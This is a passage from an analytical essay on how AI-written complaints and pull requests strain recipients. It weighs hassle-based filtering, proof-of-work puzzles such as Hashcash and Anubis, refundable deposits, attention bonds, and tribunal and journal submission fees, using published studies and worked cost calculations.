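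The share the Housing Ombudsman (2026) upheld then fell to 62% in 2025-26. Part of the fall came from a change in method. The Ombudsman now examines how the landlord handled the complaint in every case it fully investigates, even if the resident didn't object to the handling. Without the change, the share would have fallen from 68% to 65%.

Many of the failed complaints had some basis. The Ombudsman cleared the landlord in 17% of its findings, up from 13%. In another 20%, also up from 13%, it decided that the landlord had already offered a reasonable remedy. It still upheld more complaints in total because it made 25% more decisions than the year before.

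The complaints it upheld were less serious, however. Average compensation in these cases fell from £947 to £703, and findings of severe failure fell from 714 to 470. Both falls would be expected if AI brings in people with smaller problems, who used to find complaining more trouble than it was worth. They would also be expected if landlords are getting better at fixing things, which is the Ombudsman's explanation. A case can take more than a year, so many of the 2025-26 decisions probably concern complaints from a year earlier, when fewer people used chatbots.

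The Ombudsman's record so far gives little support to the idea that the effort of complaining was holding back a mass of weak complaints. The people it deterred included many whose landlords had let them down. The German courts may be different. Schmitz and colleagues write that claimants there now contest refusals more often because it has become easy, with no evidence that their chances of winning have improved. Even if their chances stayed the same, more claims would mean more people getting money they were owed and more losing cases for judges to read.

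An overall success rate can't show whether AI helps or harms an individual complaint. A chatbot might help a tenant put two years of broken promises in order, or it might hide the one fact that matters in ten pages of housing law. To separate these effects, researchers would need to follow similar grievances, some written with AI and some without, through to the decision. Simply comparing the two groups could mislead, since people who use a chatbot may have harder cases or less experience of writing to officials.

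### Two tests of who gives up

Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested more directly how hassle affects people applying for benefits. They studied areas where the US Social Security Administration had closed a local office. Staff at these offices help people apply for disability benefits. After a closure, applications from the surrounding area fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16% and stayed down.

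Suppose an area produced 1,000 applications before the closure, 500 of them successful, and 900 afterwards, 420 of them successful. If the closure affected only who applied, then 80 of the 100 people who gave up would have qualified, compared with the usual 50%. In practice, some of those 80 probably did apply but failed because nobody helped them with the paperwork. Either way, the extra hassle mostly kept people from getting benefits they would have received under the existing rules. The largest losses were among people with moderately severe conditions and people with little education.

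*Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) reports the opposite result from an experiment in Indonesia with a government program that gives cash to poor families. In some villages, a survey worker visited households, assessed their assets and automatically enrolled those that qualified. In others, people had to apply first, and the survey worker then visited the applicants and used the same test. The families who received the money were substantially poorer in the villages where they had to apply. An asset test can pass some better-off families by mistake, and presumably fewer of those families bothered to apply.

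When the researchers made applying somewhat harder still, the targeting didn't improve any further. This makes the two studies easier to reconcile. The Indonesian families went from no application to a small one, while the Americans already faced a demanding application and then lost the office that helped them with it.

The type of hassle also matters. Nichols and Zeckhauser expected ordeals to work partly because a wasted afternoon costs a well-paid person more in lost earnings. But the people who struggle most with complicated forms are often the ones who need the benefit. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's reasoning can give the opposite result if applying takes mental effort instead of time. Time is an uncertain filter too. In *Ordeal Mechanisms in Targeting*, an earlier draft on the Indonesian experiment, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues note that an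 hour spent applying may cost a rich person more money but hurt a poor person more.

Applicants also differ in how well they can predict the result. A comfortable village family knows it isn't poor, but a warehouse worker with a bad back can't easily tell whether an official will consider the injury disabling, and may give up on a valid claim when the process gets harder. That would fit the large losses among people with moderately severe conditions, though the study doesn't isolate this cause.

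A formal complaint is closer to the American disability application than to the Indonesian one. A tenant, for example, has to work out which rule the landlord broke, which body deals with it, and how to put the case in writing. AI makes this mental work easier, so it should bring in many people with good claims who used to give up. It might still be useful to keep a small burden that almost anybody could manage, such as stating in a few lines what happened and what the complainant wants done.

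### When the recipient has to answer

A maintainer can reasonably stop reading strangers' pull requests when only one in twenty is any good, but a public body usually has to keep reading complaints, because each person has a right to a hearing however weak the others' cases are. If the good complaints fall from half to a tenth of the total, the body still has to find them. Schmitz and colleagues found that the more serious cases of flooding tend to involve either claims worth a lot of money to the sender or requests that the law requires the body to process.

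Duplicate complaints can also take more work to resolve than duplicate patches. Once somebody has fixed a bug, a maintainer can close the next ten patches for it in a minute. If ten tenants in one building complain about the same leak, one repair may fix it for all of them, but each tenant may have lost different belongings and have a separate claim to compensation.

There are also fewer insincere senders to deter. In most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, ordinary people were acting in good faith. The exceptions include people in Brazil who used AI-generated medical certificates to try to get disability benefits, and organized campaigns in the US that submitted mass challenges to other people's voter registrations. A costly signal might discourage some of those senders, but in the other cases it would mostly sort sincere people by how much trouble or expense they could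 bear.

A dispute in Australia shows how much work sincere people can create. When a go-kart track in Sydney was at risk of losing its lease, its supporters used AI to help write to the city council. *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026) reports that the supporters sent 3,682 submissions, compared with a previous record of 800 for a development application. The track's operator boasted that the 345,000 words would take staff 45 days to read. But the submissions averaged about 94 words, and one person reading at an ordinary speed could finish them all in about three working days. The 45-day figure is plausible only if each submission takes about six minutes, perhaps because someone also has to log and sort it. When submissions are this short, the staff's workload depends far more on their number than on their length.

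### An unfair barrier and an overloaded office

The case for welcoming AI in complaints and claims is that their earlier volume was artificially low. Schmitz and colleagues cite research that some governments tolerate, or deliberately keep, procedures that discourage people from claiming what the law allows them. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on how many people have claimed in the past. Those budgets come under strain when AI helps other eligible people to claim, because they relied on those people not claiming.

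People with money could always hire someone to write for them. Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* describes two social housing tenants who couldn't afford lawyers, used AI legal software, and won an appeal against their housing association. This is one case, and a newspaper is more likely to report a win than a loss. Still, few people would want a filter that had stopped those two from appealing. Schmitz and colleagues warn that new hurdles deter poor and vulnerable people more than others, and in 14 of their 84 cases governments had already added such hurdles.

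A senior caseworker for a Labour MP in the British Parliament says that AI has had some part in half of the emails the office receives (quoted in Сизов, 2026, *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами*). The caseworker, who has been in the job for ten years, finds the messages more complicated, slower to deal with and more draining. Lewis (2026), in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, reports that a Welsh council has noticed more complaints about its social services that were probably written with AI.

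In *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026), New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman recognizes that AI can help people who have trouble expressing a concern. But it adds that AI can also make complaints too complex, overemphasize trivial details and insert false statements, so investigators need longer to find out what is wrong. The German judges' association also thinks chatbots could help claimants, but it warns in the title of its press release that AI endangers people's entitlements and burdens the courts.

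Much of this extra work does not help the complainant. A tenant with no heating gains little from six pages of case law, some of it possibly invented. After a surge in complaints compiled with AI, Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked complainants to "submit something short and to the point" (Brennan, 2026, *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*). People can follow that advice without money or a lawyer, and a chatbot can shorten a complaint as easily as it can pad one. Shorter complaints would help most in the 34 cases where requests became harder to handle without becoming more numerous.

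A costly signal won't help much when more people have valid complaints, and an overloaded office can itself keep people out. Deshpande and Li found that office closures did harm mainly by crowding neighboring offices, and less through longer journeys or lost information. The crowding wasn't designed to test who needed help. If AI floods a complaint office with submissions, long waits could similarly drive away people with good cases, while those with more time and confidence keep pursuing theirs.

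More staff would shorten the wait, and landlords fund the Housing Ombudsman's staff. The Housing Ombudsman (2026) raised landlords' annual fee from £8.03 to £9.64 per home for 2026-27 because complaints kept increasing. That brings in roughly £8 million more a year across about five million homes. The Ombudsman also plans to explore fees that take account of how well a landlord handles complaints. Such fees would give landlords a financial reason to put things right early, and residents could still complain for free. But social landlords depend heavily on rent, so residents may end up paying part of the fees through their rent.

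## Cost calculations for proof of work

The Housing Ombudsman pays for extra staff by charging landlords. Proof of work instead makes the sender spend computing time, so nobody needs a bank card. Its inventors meant it to deter junk email, and twenty years ago researchers argued over how much computation it should require. Website owners have recently revived it against AI crawlers, which download pages in bulk.

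### A puzzle that is slow to solve and quick to check

Dwork and Naor (1992) wrote *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* after one of them returned from a short vacation to 241 messages. They proposed requiring a sender's computer to compute a "pricing function" for each message. This might take the sender ten seconds, and the recipient could check the result in a hundredth of a second. Sending a thousand messages would have to take about a thousand times as much computation as sending one. Recipients could exempt frequent correspondents, and a central authority would hold a shortcut for computing the function, for use in approved mass mailings such as calls for papers.

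Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently in 1997, needs no authority. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that nobody can predict without running the function. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the date and a number, hashes them, and looks at whether the result starts with k zeros. If it doesn't, the computer changes the number and tries again. Each bit has an even chance of being zero, so

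chance of success on each try = 1/2^k

average number of tries = 2^k.

The recipient needs only one hash to check the answer, as *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) explains. Each extra zero bit required in the hash doubles the sender's average work. Sixteen zero bits take 65,536 tries on average, and 27 take about 134 million. By chance, about one sender in twenty will need more than three times the average.

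*Hashcash* (Back, 2002) addresses several ways to cheat. Including the recipient's address in each puzzle stops a sender from using one solution for many recipients, and each recipient keeps a list of used solutions so that none works twice. An attacker could still spend a year preparing solutions that all become valid on the same day, so Back suggests also including something nobody can know in advance, such as that week's winning lottery numbers. A server that can reply before the sender starts work can set its own challenge and raise the difficulty k when it is busy.

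### The price of an email

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated in two ways how long the puzzle would have to take.

Suppose spammers buy their own computers. Each machine costs about $1 a day, including its purchase price, electricity and internet connection, and a spammer with 100 machines might want to earn another $1 a day from each. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents a message. At that price, a machine must send 2,000 messages a day to bring in $2. To keep it below that number, the puzzle has to take about 43 seconds per message, which is the 86,400 seconds in a day divided by 2,000.

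The going rate in 2004 was much lower, about 0.005 cents a message, so a puzzle of around two seconds would have been enough. But Laurie and Clayton expected the price to rise again if spam became harder to send. With about three sales per 100,000 messages, an advertiser paying 0.1 cents a message needs a profit of $33 a sale to break even. Some companies were selling fake medicines for $59.95 that cost $2.50 to make.

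Spammers could also hijack other people's computers and pay nothing for electricity or hardware. Spam would fall to 1% of legitimate email only if the world's spammers sent no more than 250 million messages a day. Spread over a million hijacked machines, that limit is 250 messages a day per machine, or one every 346 seconds.

The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, well below either limit. But some people send far more, so Laurie and Clayton looked at a day of logs for about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

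| | Spammers buy computers | Spammers hijack computers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per puzzle | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Spammer's limit compared with average legitimate use | 8 times | 4 times |
| Customers over the limit, by day | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Customers over the limit, by hour | 5% | 13% |

The first column assumes that spammers buy machines that are four times as fast as everyone else's. The hourly figures are worse because many people switch on a computer, send a batch of email and switch it off, while a spammer's machine runs all night. Laurie and Clayton had hoped for a gap of many orders of magnitude between what legitimate senders needed and what spammers could do, but concluded that a puzzle on every email was not viable.

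Back objected that only the first message between two people needed a puzzle. Laurie replied in *3. Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that such exemptions might well change the result but would add many complications, and that the paper was meant to test proof of work by itself.

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, kept the long computation time but made it depend on the sender's reputation. In the simpler of their two schemes, a new sender's computer works for 350 seconds on each of the first 14 emails and 10 seconds on each one after that. If a spam filter flags a message, the time returns to 350 seconds for the next 14. They assumed a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate email. In their simulation, spammers averaged about 349 seconds per message and legitimate senders about 52.

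Most of those 52 seconds come from the filter's mistakes. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails, a legitimate email has about a 13% chance of being one of the 14 that follow a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 5%, legitimate senders would average more than 180 seconds.

Laurie and Clayton's objection is much weaker for submissions, because hardly any sincere stranger needs to open hundreds of pull requests a day, and a project can exempt its regular contributors. Liu and Camp's remedy is also weaker, because it depends on software that can classify each message almost perfectly, and a maintainer who had such software for patches wouldn't need the puzzle. Somebody who reports two bugs in a lifetime would have to do as much work as a newcomer both times. Liu and Camp could justify suspecting newcomers, because by one estimate over 95% of email from previously unseen addresses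 was spam or otherwise malicious. Maintainers in Afroz and colleagues' sample, by contrast, merged about 40% of one-time contributors' pull requests.

### The price of a submission

The calculations for submissions below are illustrative and assume that a processor core rents for $0.03 an hour and a reviewer's time is worth $60 an hour. At these rates, a minute of core time costs $0.0005 and a 20-minute review costs $20.

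| Amount the puzzle has to match | Core-minutes | Time on one core |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40, the sender's average gain | 800 | 13 hours |
| $1, the agent's own computing bill | 2,000 | 33 hours |
| $20, the review | 40,000 | 28 days |

A puzzle that cost the sender $20, as much as the review costs the maintainer, would take one core four weeks to solve. An eight-core laptop would have to run at full load for three and a half days. An agent's owner could rent a thousand cores and finish in 40 minutes for the same $20.

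Proof of work deters a sender if it costs more than the sender expects to gain, even if it costs less than the review. For the agent's owner in the earlier example, who expects to gain 40 cents, that still means 13 hours of computation on one core.

An agent's owner already pays for computation. If the AI model uses $1 worth to read the project, write a patch and test it, a one-minute puzzle would add 0.05% to the bill. If the agent produced a quick bug report for five cents, the puzzle would add 1%. An owner who sent a thousand submissions in a day would pay an extra 50 cents, and the people receiving them would have 333 hours of reading. The wait wouldn't bother the owner either, since the agent can start the next patch while the puzzle runs.

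### Anubis and the crawlers

Crawlers burden a project's servers rather than its maintainers, because they fetch pages but send nothing to read. Slashdot, quoting Ars Technica, reports that traffic from Amazon's crawlers repeatedly took down the developer Xe Iaso's code server in early 2025. Blocking the crawlers failed because they misidentified themselves and moved between home internet addresses. Iaso then wrote Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before the site loads. By default, the solution needs 16 zeros and is valid for a week.

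Some operators adopted proof of work reluctantly. A kernel.org administrator who posts as monsieuricon wrote, "I can't express how much I hate this", but was facing requests for millions of code changes from millions of addresses. Purism, which was still having outages of two to five minutes after upgrading its server, said it was a difficult decision to require a recent browser with JavaScript.

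Scrappey, which sells scraping tools, reports that Anubis kept most scrapers off the code-hosting site Codeberg for several months. In August 2025, Codeberg announced that many bots could now solve its puzzles. That November, Brucker (2025) reported in *More attacks by dump AI-bots* using Anubis "with quite some success", but expected crawlers to start solving the puzzles once enough sites used them. Jonathan Corbet of LWN had held off installing anything similar for the same reason.

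In *Anubis* (Ormandy), the security researcher Tavis Ormandy worked out what solving Anubis's puzzles would cost. He tested a small cloud machine that Google lends out for free. It could try about 2.1 million hashes a second, enough to solve 32 puzzles at the default difficulty. Taking the project's 11,508 stars on GitHub as a rough count of the sites using it, he calculated that the machine could obtain a week's access to all of them in six minutes. He also noticed that Anubis would accept the same solution again the next day, which is the double spending that Back had warned about. The maintainer fixed the flaw within minutes of his report.

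Ormandy's estimate assumes that a crawler keeps its week-long passes. Many crawlers may discard them and have to solve a new puzzle for every page. Even then, a million puzzles would take the same machine less than nine hours and cost about 26 cents at $0.03 an hour.

If hashing costs so little, something else must have kept the crawlers out. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up test websites behind various defenses and sent 12 automated tools to visit them. Anubis stopped the three simple download programs, which can't run JavaScript. The three tools that control a real browser and the six AI agents all got through. The obstacle therefore seems to be the need to run a browser or write a solver, which is a nuisance at first but hardly matters afterward. Anubis also checks the name a visiting program gives for itself, and Fayolle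 and colleagues think this probably helped catch the simple programs.

Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, the waiting screen for Anubis, describes the program as a "compromise" and a placeholder that gives its developers time to find better ways of recognizing automated browsers.

### Cheapest for whoever owns the most hardware

On the Arch Linux mailing list, a visitor to the project's wiki reported that his browser computed 2,800 hashes a second and took 40 seconds to get in (*Notice that flashed on wiki access today*, 2025). Another user waited less than a second. Ormandy's free machine is about 750 times as fast as the first visitor's browser. Software can account for most of such a gap, since browser code may run far slower than a dedicated program.

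If submissions required the 27-zero puzzle calculated above, which takes Ormandy's machine about a minute, the Arch visitor's browser would take 13 hours to solve it. A purpose-built program would narrow the gap, but a tenant complaining from an old phone is unlikely to install one.

Delays can also be hard to explain. *Difficulty accessing Gitlab through proof-of-work/Anubis* describes a user of the code server for GNOME, a Linux desktop, who got in within seconds with one browser and in 20 to 30 seconds on an Android phone. The same user's main Firefox profile was still calculating after half an hour. Others can't get in at all, including flysideways (2025), who reports in *Anubis Blocking My Gentoo Browsers* being blocked when using browsers with strict default settings. Anubis needs modern JavaScript, and Techaro asks visitors to turn off privacy plugins that interfere with it.

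Screen reader users with an up-to-date browser should have less trouble with Anubis than with a test that asks them to pick out pictures, because the computer solves the puzzle for them. But some blind people use text-only browsers, which can't run Anubis.

The volunteers who develop GHC, the main compiler for the Haskell programming language, put Anubis in front of their bug tracker. Ben proposed it in June 2025, hoping it would reduce spam and crawling and make the site more accessible. In *Is the Anubis bot checker in gitlab broken?*, a user who had found a crash describes trying for several days to see whether anyone had already reported it, but nearly every click led back to the puzzle. Maintainers ask people to look for duplicates before filing a bug, and the puzzle got in the way of a user who was trying to do so.

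Computing time is nearly the opposite of a good signal because it burdens people with slow devices most. The fivefold gap in benefits from the earlier example couldn't offset a 750-fold disadvantage in cost. Someone using hijacked machines pays nothing for the computing. A solved puzzle also shows only that a processor was available, not whether the sender ran the tests, understood the patch or has a broken boiler.

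Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, developed puzzles whose solving time depends on how fast a computer can reach its memory, which varies less between machines than processor speed does. Laurie and Clayton estimate that the fastest machines would still solve them about four times as fast as the slowest. These puzzles would be much fairer to people with old computers, but a minute of computing would still cost far too little to deter an agent's owner.

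In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tried to impose a higher cost on agents by making them generate reasoning text. Each puzzle is a list of general-knowledge clues, and the first letters of the answers spell a hidden word. Solving a puzzle can take up to 9.2 times as much computation as creating it. In a test on a live website, human participants spent 11 minutes and solved only some of the puzzles, while an AI agent solved them all in two to five minutes.

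### Floods of nearly worthless requests

Proof of work suits cases where each attempt is worth almost nothing to the person making it. In the discussion of flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis*, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek gives the example of password guessing. An attacker may make millions of wrong guesses for each right one, so requiring a little computation per guess burdens the attacker almost exclusively. Spammers also earn very little per attempt. If a message earns 0.005 cents, six seconds of computation on a $0.03-an-hour core would wipe out that revenue. A submission worth 40 cents to its sender is worth 8,000 times as much as that message.

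Crawling is somewhere in between. In a 2026 Hacker News exchange with semiquaver, the user wongarsu argued that Anubis would work well if browsers could solve its puzzles nearly as fast as specialized programs, because bots open so many more pages than people do. A puzzle that protects a server's time can also cost about as much as that time, since both sides are paying for computation. A reviewer's time, at the $1 a minute used above, costs 2,000 times as much as a core's.

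A complaint office could still use a puzzle to keep its website running. If a prankster's script tried to submit the online form a million times in one night, a one-minute puzzle would bring the computing bill to $500, a lot to spend on a prank. The office could follow Back's suggestion and turn the puzzle on only when traffic was unusually heavy, and keep a phone line open for people whose devices couldn't solve it. But the puzzle would add only 50 cents to the cost of sending a thousand plausible complaints, all of which the staff would have to read.

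## Fees and refundable deposits

Charging money avoids the main weakness of proof of work, because owning a thousand processors doesn't reduce a $20 charge. A recipient can charge everyone a fee, or take a deposit and refund it unless the submission is abusive or worthless.

### What a $20 deposit costs each sender

Suppose a project asks strangers to post $20 with each pull request, the cost of a 20-minute review in the earlier example. Its maintainers sometimes misjudge people, so a sincere sender forfeits the deposit 5% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time. On average they lose

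sincere sender: $20 × 0.05 = $1

insincere sender: $20 × 0.90 = $18.

A flat fee would have to be $18 to deter the same people. The deposit costs sincere senders far less because what each person ends up paying depends on the reviewer's verdict. It works like the penalties that keep sparrows' signals honest, and because senders pay in advance, they can't escape the penalty by opening a new account.

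The deposit can also be much smaller than the cost of a review. In the earlier example, the agent's owner expected to gain 40 cents from each submission. A 50-cent deposit would cost that owner 45 cents on average and a sincere sender 2.5 cents.

Reviewers' mistakes quickly erode this advantage:

| How well reviewers judge | Sincere sender loses | Insincere sender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Carefully (5% and 90% forfeit) | $1 | $18 |
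| In a hurry (20% and 60% forfeit) | $4 | $12 |
| At random (half of each forfeit) | $10 | $10 |

The last row replaces the deposit with a $10 fee. A deposit's effect also depends on the rule for forfeiting it. Maintainers in Afroz and colleagues' sample merged about 40% of one-time contributors' pull requests. If they had kept a $20 deposit on everything they didn't merge, these contributors would have lost an average of $12, and some would have lost their deposit only because they fixed something the project didn't want fixed. A narrower rule would protect those people, but it would also refund more insincere senders, because a polished fix for an imaginary bug can look like an honest mistake.

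A reviewer who keeps forfeited deposits earns $20 by rejecting a good patch, and could then have an AI write the same fix. Sending the money to charity removes this incentive but leaves the reviewer unpaid for reading bad submissions.

Some insincere senders stand to gain more than $18. A one-in-twenty chance at a $500 bug bounty is worth $25, so a bounty hunter would post the $20 and still expect to profit. Someone trying to get malicious code into a popular library would pay far more.

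Some sincere senders can't spare $20 for a deposit. They expect to lose only $1, but they have to put down the full amount and do without it until somebody reviews their work. De Icaza's team has 60 to 80 unsent improvements to Godot, and submitting them all at once would tie up at least $1,200. A project could limit the wait by returning any deposit automatically after a month.

### Attention bonds for email

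Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, worked out the theory of such deposits for email. They called theirs an attention bond. A recipient announces a price, and any stranger who wants to be read must post it. After reading the message, the recipient decides whether to keep the money. If the recipient keeps a bond of φ with probability p, the stranger writes only when

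value of being read > cost of sending + pφ.

The sender knows roughly what the message is worth before sending it, but the recipient finds out only by reading it. The bond makes the sender, who is better informed, decide whether the message deserves attention.

A recipient who always keeps the bond will set it too high. Suppose sending is free apart from the bond, and a message's value to its sender is equally likely to be anything from zero to $3. Reading a message takes $1 worth of the recipient's attention and brings 20 cents of benefit on average, regardless of its value to the sender. The best bond for both sides together is 80 cents, the recipient's average net loss from reading a message. By Loder and colleagues' formula, the recipient does best with a bond of $1.90. Senders would send 73% of messages at 80 cents but only 37% at $1.90. In this example, senders and recipient together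 are worse off at $1.90 than with no bond, because the bond stops too many messages worth sending.

Even so, Loder and colleagues show that a bond can do better than a spam filter that never makes a mistake, mostly where senders have a lot to gain. The filter blocks every message that isn't worth the recipient's time, even when the message matters enough to the sender that a payment could make up for the nuisance.

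They also considered good and bad senders who must post the same bond. The recipient can keep the bad senders' money more often, so that bad senders pay more on average. Loder and colleagues prove that a self-interested recipient will do this only if

extra value of good messages to the recipient > extra gain of good senders from being read.

The first difference is between averages, and the second is between the most that each kind of sender can gain. If good senders have much more at stake, the recipient does better by exploiting them. This is a problem for open channels, where sincere senders often have more at stake. A tenant without heating would accept losing the deposit for a chance of being heard, so an office that wanted money would do better to target the tenant than a prankster.

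Loder and colleagues give several reasons why recipients might return bonds they could keep. Returning a bond shows the sender that the recipient wants to hear more, and a reputation for refunds attracts people who have little to gain from writing. Both reasons apply to volunteer projects, which need contributors. Loder and colleagues also suggest giving forfeited bonds to a charity or the government, which removes the recipient's motive to cheat.

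A flat fee can't distinguish between senders in this way. In Loder and colleagues' model, a tax on every message helps only when it drives out a whole class of senders, and people who wanted to hear from that class no longer receive its messages. The bond also applies only to first contact, since recipients can exempt anyone they already know.

Attention bonds never became a normal part of email. Joseph and Thevaranjan (2008), in *Investigating pricing solutions to combat spam*, describe bonds as less well known than email postage, which they regard as essentially a tax. Large providers were more interested in charging senders themselves, and AOL and Yahoo planned to sell bulk senders direct access to inboxes. In BU Today's *how to kill spam dead in its tracks*, Van Alstyne said he expected these plans to reduce fraudulent mail but increase unsolicited advertising.

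In *Attention Bonds* (2008), a post on the blog Internet and e-mail policy and practice, John Levine gives practical reasons to doubt that bonds could work. Once email involves real money, criminals can set up fake banks that vouch for worthless bonds, or trick people into writing to them and keep the deposits. PayPal was handling about 500,000 payments a day, and Levine estimated that if one email in a hundred carried a bond, the system would need to process about a thousand times as many payments. Senders could also forge their identities, and if that problem were solved, recipients could block spammers by reputation without using bonds. A two-dollar bond would be a large part of a week's spending money for someone in a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal, who probably had no bank account to pay it from. These are one critic's predictions, since no large bond system existed to study.

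Levine's objection about scale is much weaker for submissions. A project might get fifty pull requests from strangers in a month, and the strangers already have GitHub accounts. The objection about people without bank accounts is just as strong here.

### Employment tribunal fees in Britain

Britain charged workers to use its previously free employment tribunals from July 2013 to July 2017. These tribunals hear disputes over issues such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017) ended the fees and describes their effects in detail. A worker claiming alone had to pay £390 for a simple claim and £1,200 for a complex one, part on filing and the rest before the hearing. The government mainly wanted users to bear more of the tribunals' costs, but it also hoped to deter weak and vexatious claims.

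Officials had assumed that every £100 of fees would reduce claims by 1% to 5%. Even at 5%, simple claims would have fallen by about 20% and complex ones by about 60%. Claims actually fell by 66% to 70% overall, and simple claims fell more than complex ones even though they cost a third as much to bring. In its review, the government estimated that the improving economy would have reduced individual claims by only about 8%.

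If the fees had deterred mostly weak claims, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded. Instead, that share was consistently lower than in the nine months before the fees, and the government accepted that it had no basis for saying that only stronger cases were going ahead. Two barristers, Bryden and Salter, quoted in New Law Journal's *Employment fees*, put it slightly differently, saying the success rate "barely shifted at all".

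In their version, if 500 of every 1,000 claims succeeded before the fees, then after claims fell by two-thirds, about 167 of the remaining 333 would succeed. The fees would have removed 333 winning claims along with 333 losing ones. As in the case described earlier, the charge would shorten the queue without changing the share of good submissions.

Settlements complicate this test, because the success rate covers only disputes that became claims. Acas, the public conciliation service, tries to settle disputes before they reach a tribunal. The share of disputes brought to Acas that ended without a claim rose from 22% in 2012-13 to 80% in 2015-16. If the workers with the strongest cases were settling, the success rate could have stayed low even while fees discouraged weak claims. But many of these disputes ended without a settlement. When Acas's researchers asked workers why they had given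 up on an unresolved dispute, the most common reason was the fees, and over two-thirds of those who gave that reason said they couldn't afford them. Some employers also seem to have delayed negotiating to see whether the worker would pay. A landlord might do the same if tenants had to pay to complain.

The fees clearly changed the size of successful claims. Before the fees, 34% of successful race discrimination claims brought awards of under £3,000, compared with 8% in 2015-16, and the median award rose from £4,831 to £13,760. Awards for unfair dismissal also rose. Judges reported that claims for unpaid wages and holiday pay had fallen especially sharply.

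A simple calculation shows why the fees sorted claims by size. Tribunals normally ordered a losing employer to repay the worker's fees, so in principle the fees worked like a deposit that only losing claimants forfeited. But a survey from just before the fees were introduced found that only 49% of successful claimants ever received their full award. We assume that repaid fees are as hard to collect as awards, and we ignore partial payments.

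| | Strong small claim | Weak large claim |
|---|---|---|
| Award if successful | £500 | £13,760 |
| Chance of winning | 70% | 20% |
| Fee | £390 | £1,200 |
| Expected receipts, including the repaid fee | £305 | £1,466 |
| Expected gain after paying the fee | −£85 | £266 |

The worker with the weak case brings a claim, while the worker with the strong case does not. If employers always paid what they owed, the strong small claim would be worth £233 and the worker would bring it. So a refundable charge can deter good claims just because the refund is unreliable.

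The fees also kept out people with little money. The government had expected 77% of claimants to get a full or partial waiver. Hardly any did at first, and only about 29% did by 2016. A worker with £3,000 in savings, including a partner's, got no waiver, even if the money was a redundancy payment that had to last until the next job. A couple who both worked full-time on the minimum wage would normally have paid the full £390. Officials could make exceptions for hardship, but did so only 31 times in a year with 86,130 individual claims.

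The Supreme Court unanimously struck the fees down. It reasoned that claims had fallen so sharply and for so long that a significant number of people must have found the fees unaffordable, according to Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor [2017] UKSC 51* (2017). The court held that fees must be reasonably affordable in practice, and that a family should not have to give up ordinary spending to enforce its rights. It also found that the fees were indirectly discriminatory, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Union wins Supreme Court battle over imposition of fees in employment tribunals* (2017). The union that brought the case expected refunds of more than £27 million.

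On this evidence, the fees kept out small claims and poor claimants more than they kept out weak claims. Small claims and poor claimants overlap because awards often depend on pay, so low-paid workers tend to have smaller claims. The fees also raised little money. The government had hoped to recover about a third of the tribunals' costs but recovered 13% after waivers.

Governments may now be tempted to repeat the experiment because of AI. Schmitz and colleagues report that Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, citing a wave of AI-generated ones. They find that fees are among the quickest responses to flooding. The problem seen in the tribunals seems worse for information requests, because a successful request brings no award. A resident who asks for a bridge inspection report may help thousands of people who use the bridge but gain little personally,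 so even a modest fee could stop the request. A flat fee also gives nobody a reason to write shorter requests, so it would do little for an office struggling with long ones.

### Charging researchers to submit

Economics journals have long charged authors to submit papers, whether or not they accept them. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, checked 500 economics journals in July 2026 and found that 113 charge, with a median fee of about $143. Prestigious journals are much more likely to charge, with 68% of the top 50 doing so compared with 2% of the bottom 50.

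Fourie's model explains who pays. An author whom one journal rejects can try the next one down, so the prize from submitting is only the difference between the two, and waiting for a decision reduces it. Suppose publishing in the better journal is worth $10,000 to an author and the fallback is worth $6,000. If waiting takes 2% off the value of whatever comes later, an author with a 10% chance of acceptance gains

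0.98 × ($6,000 + 0.10 × $4,000) − $6,000 = $272

and will pay $143. With a 5% chance, the gain is only $76, and the author goes straight to the second journal. So far the fee has sorted the papers well. But now take an author who also has a 5% chance but needs a publication to keep a job, and values both journals twice as much. That author gains $152 and pays. As Fourie notes, a fee selects the papers whose authors value the attempt most, and these are the best papers only if the authors with most to gain also tend to have better work.

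An author who won't pay one journal's fee can submit the paper to another, so the fee reduces the total work of reviewing only if some authors give up, try fewer journals, or move to journals that ask for fewer reviewer reports. A deposit at one open source project could likewise shift reviewing work to other projects if the agents' owners went there instead. An unwanted fix for one program is useless to another, but an owner who only wants merged pull requests can direct the agent to a different project.

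Large AI conferences face the same pressure, and one now charges for submissions. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) met jointly with its European counterpart in Bremen in August 2026. IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) required a $100 fee for each submission, except for a paper whose authors appeared on no other submission. A researcher with one paper could therefore pay nothing, whereas one with two paid $200 because neither paper was exempt. A student's only paper also lost the exemption if a supervisor who co-wrote it was an author of another submission.

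IJCAI asked for the money within a week of the paper deadline and said it would go toward supporting reviewers. According to IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits*, reviewers who took on extra work get free registration, while others get 50% or 25% off. Any money left over goes to the next year's reviewers.

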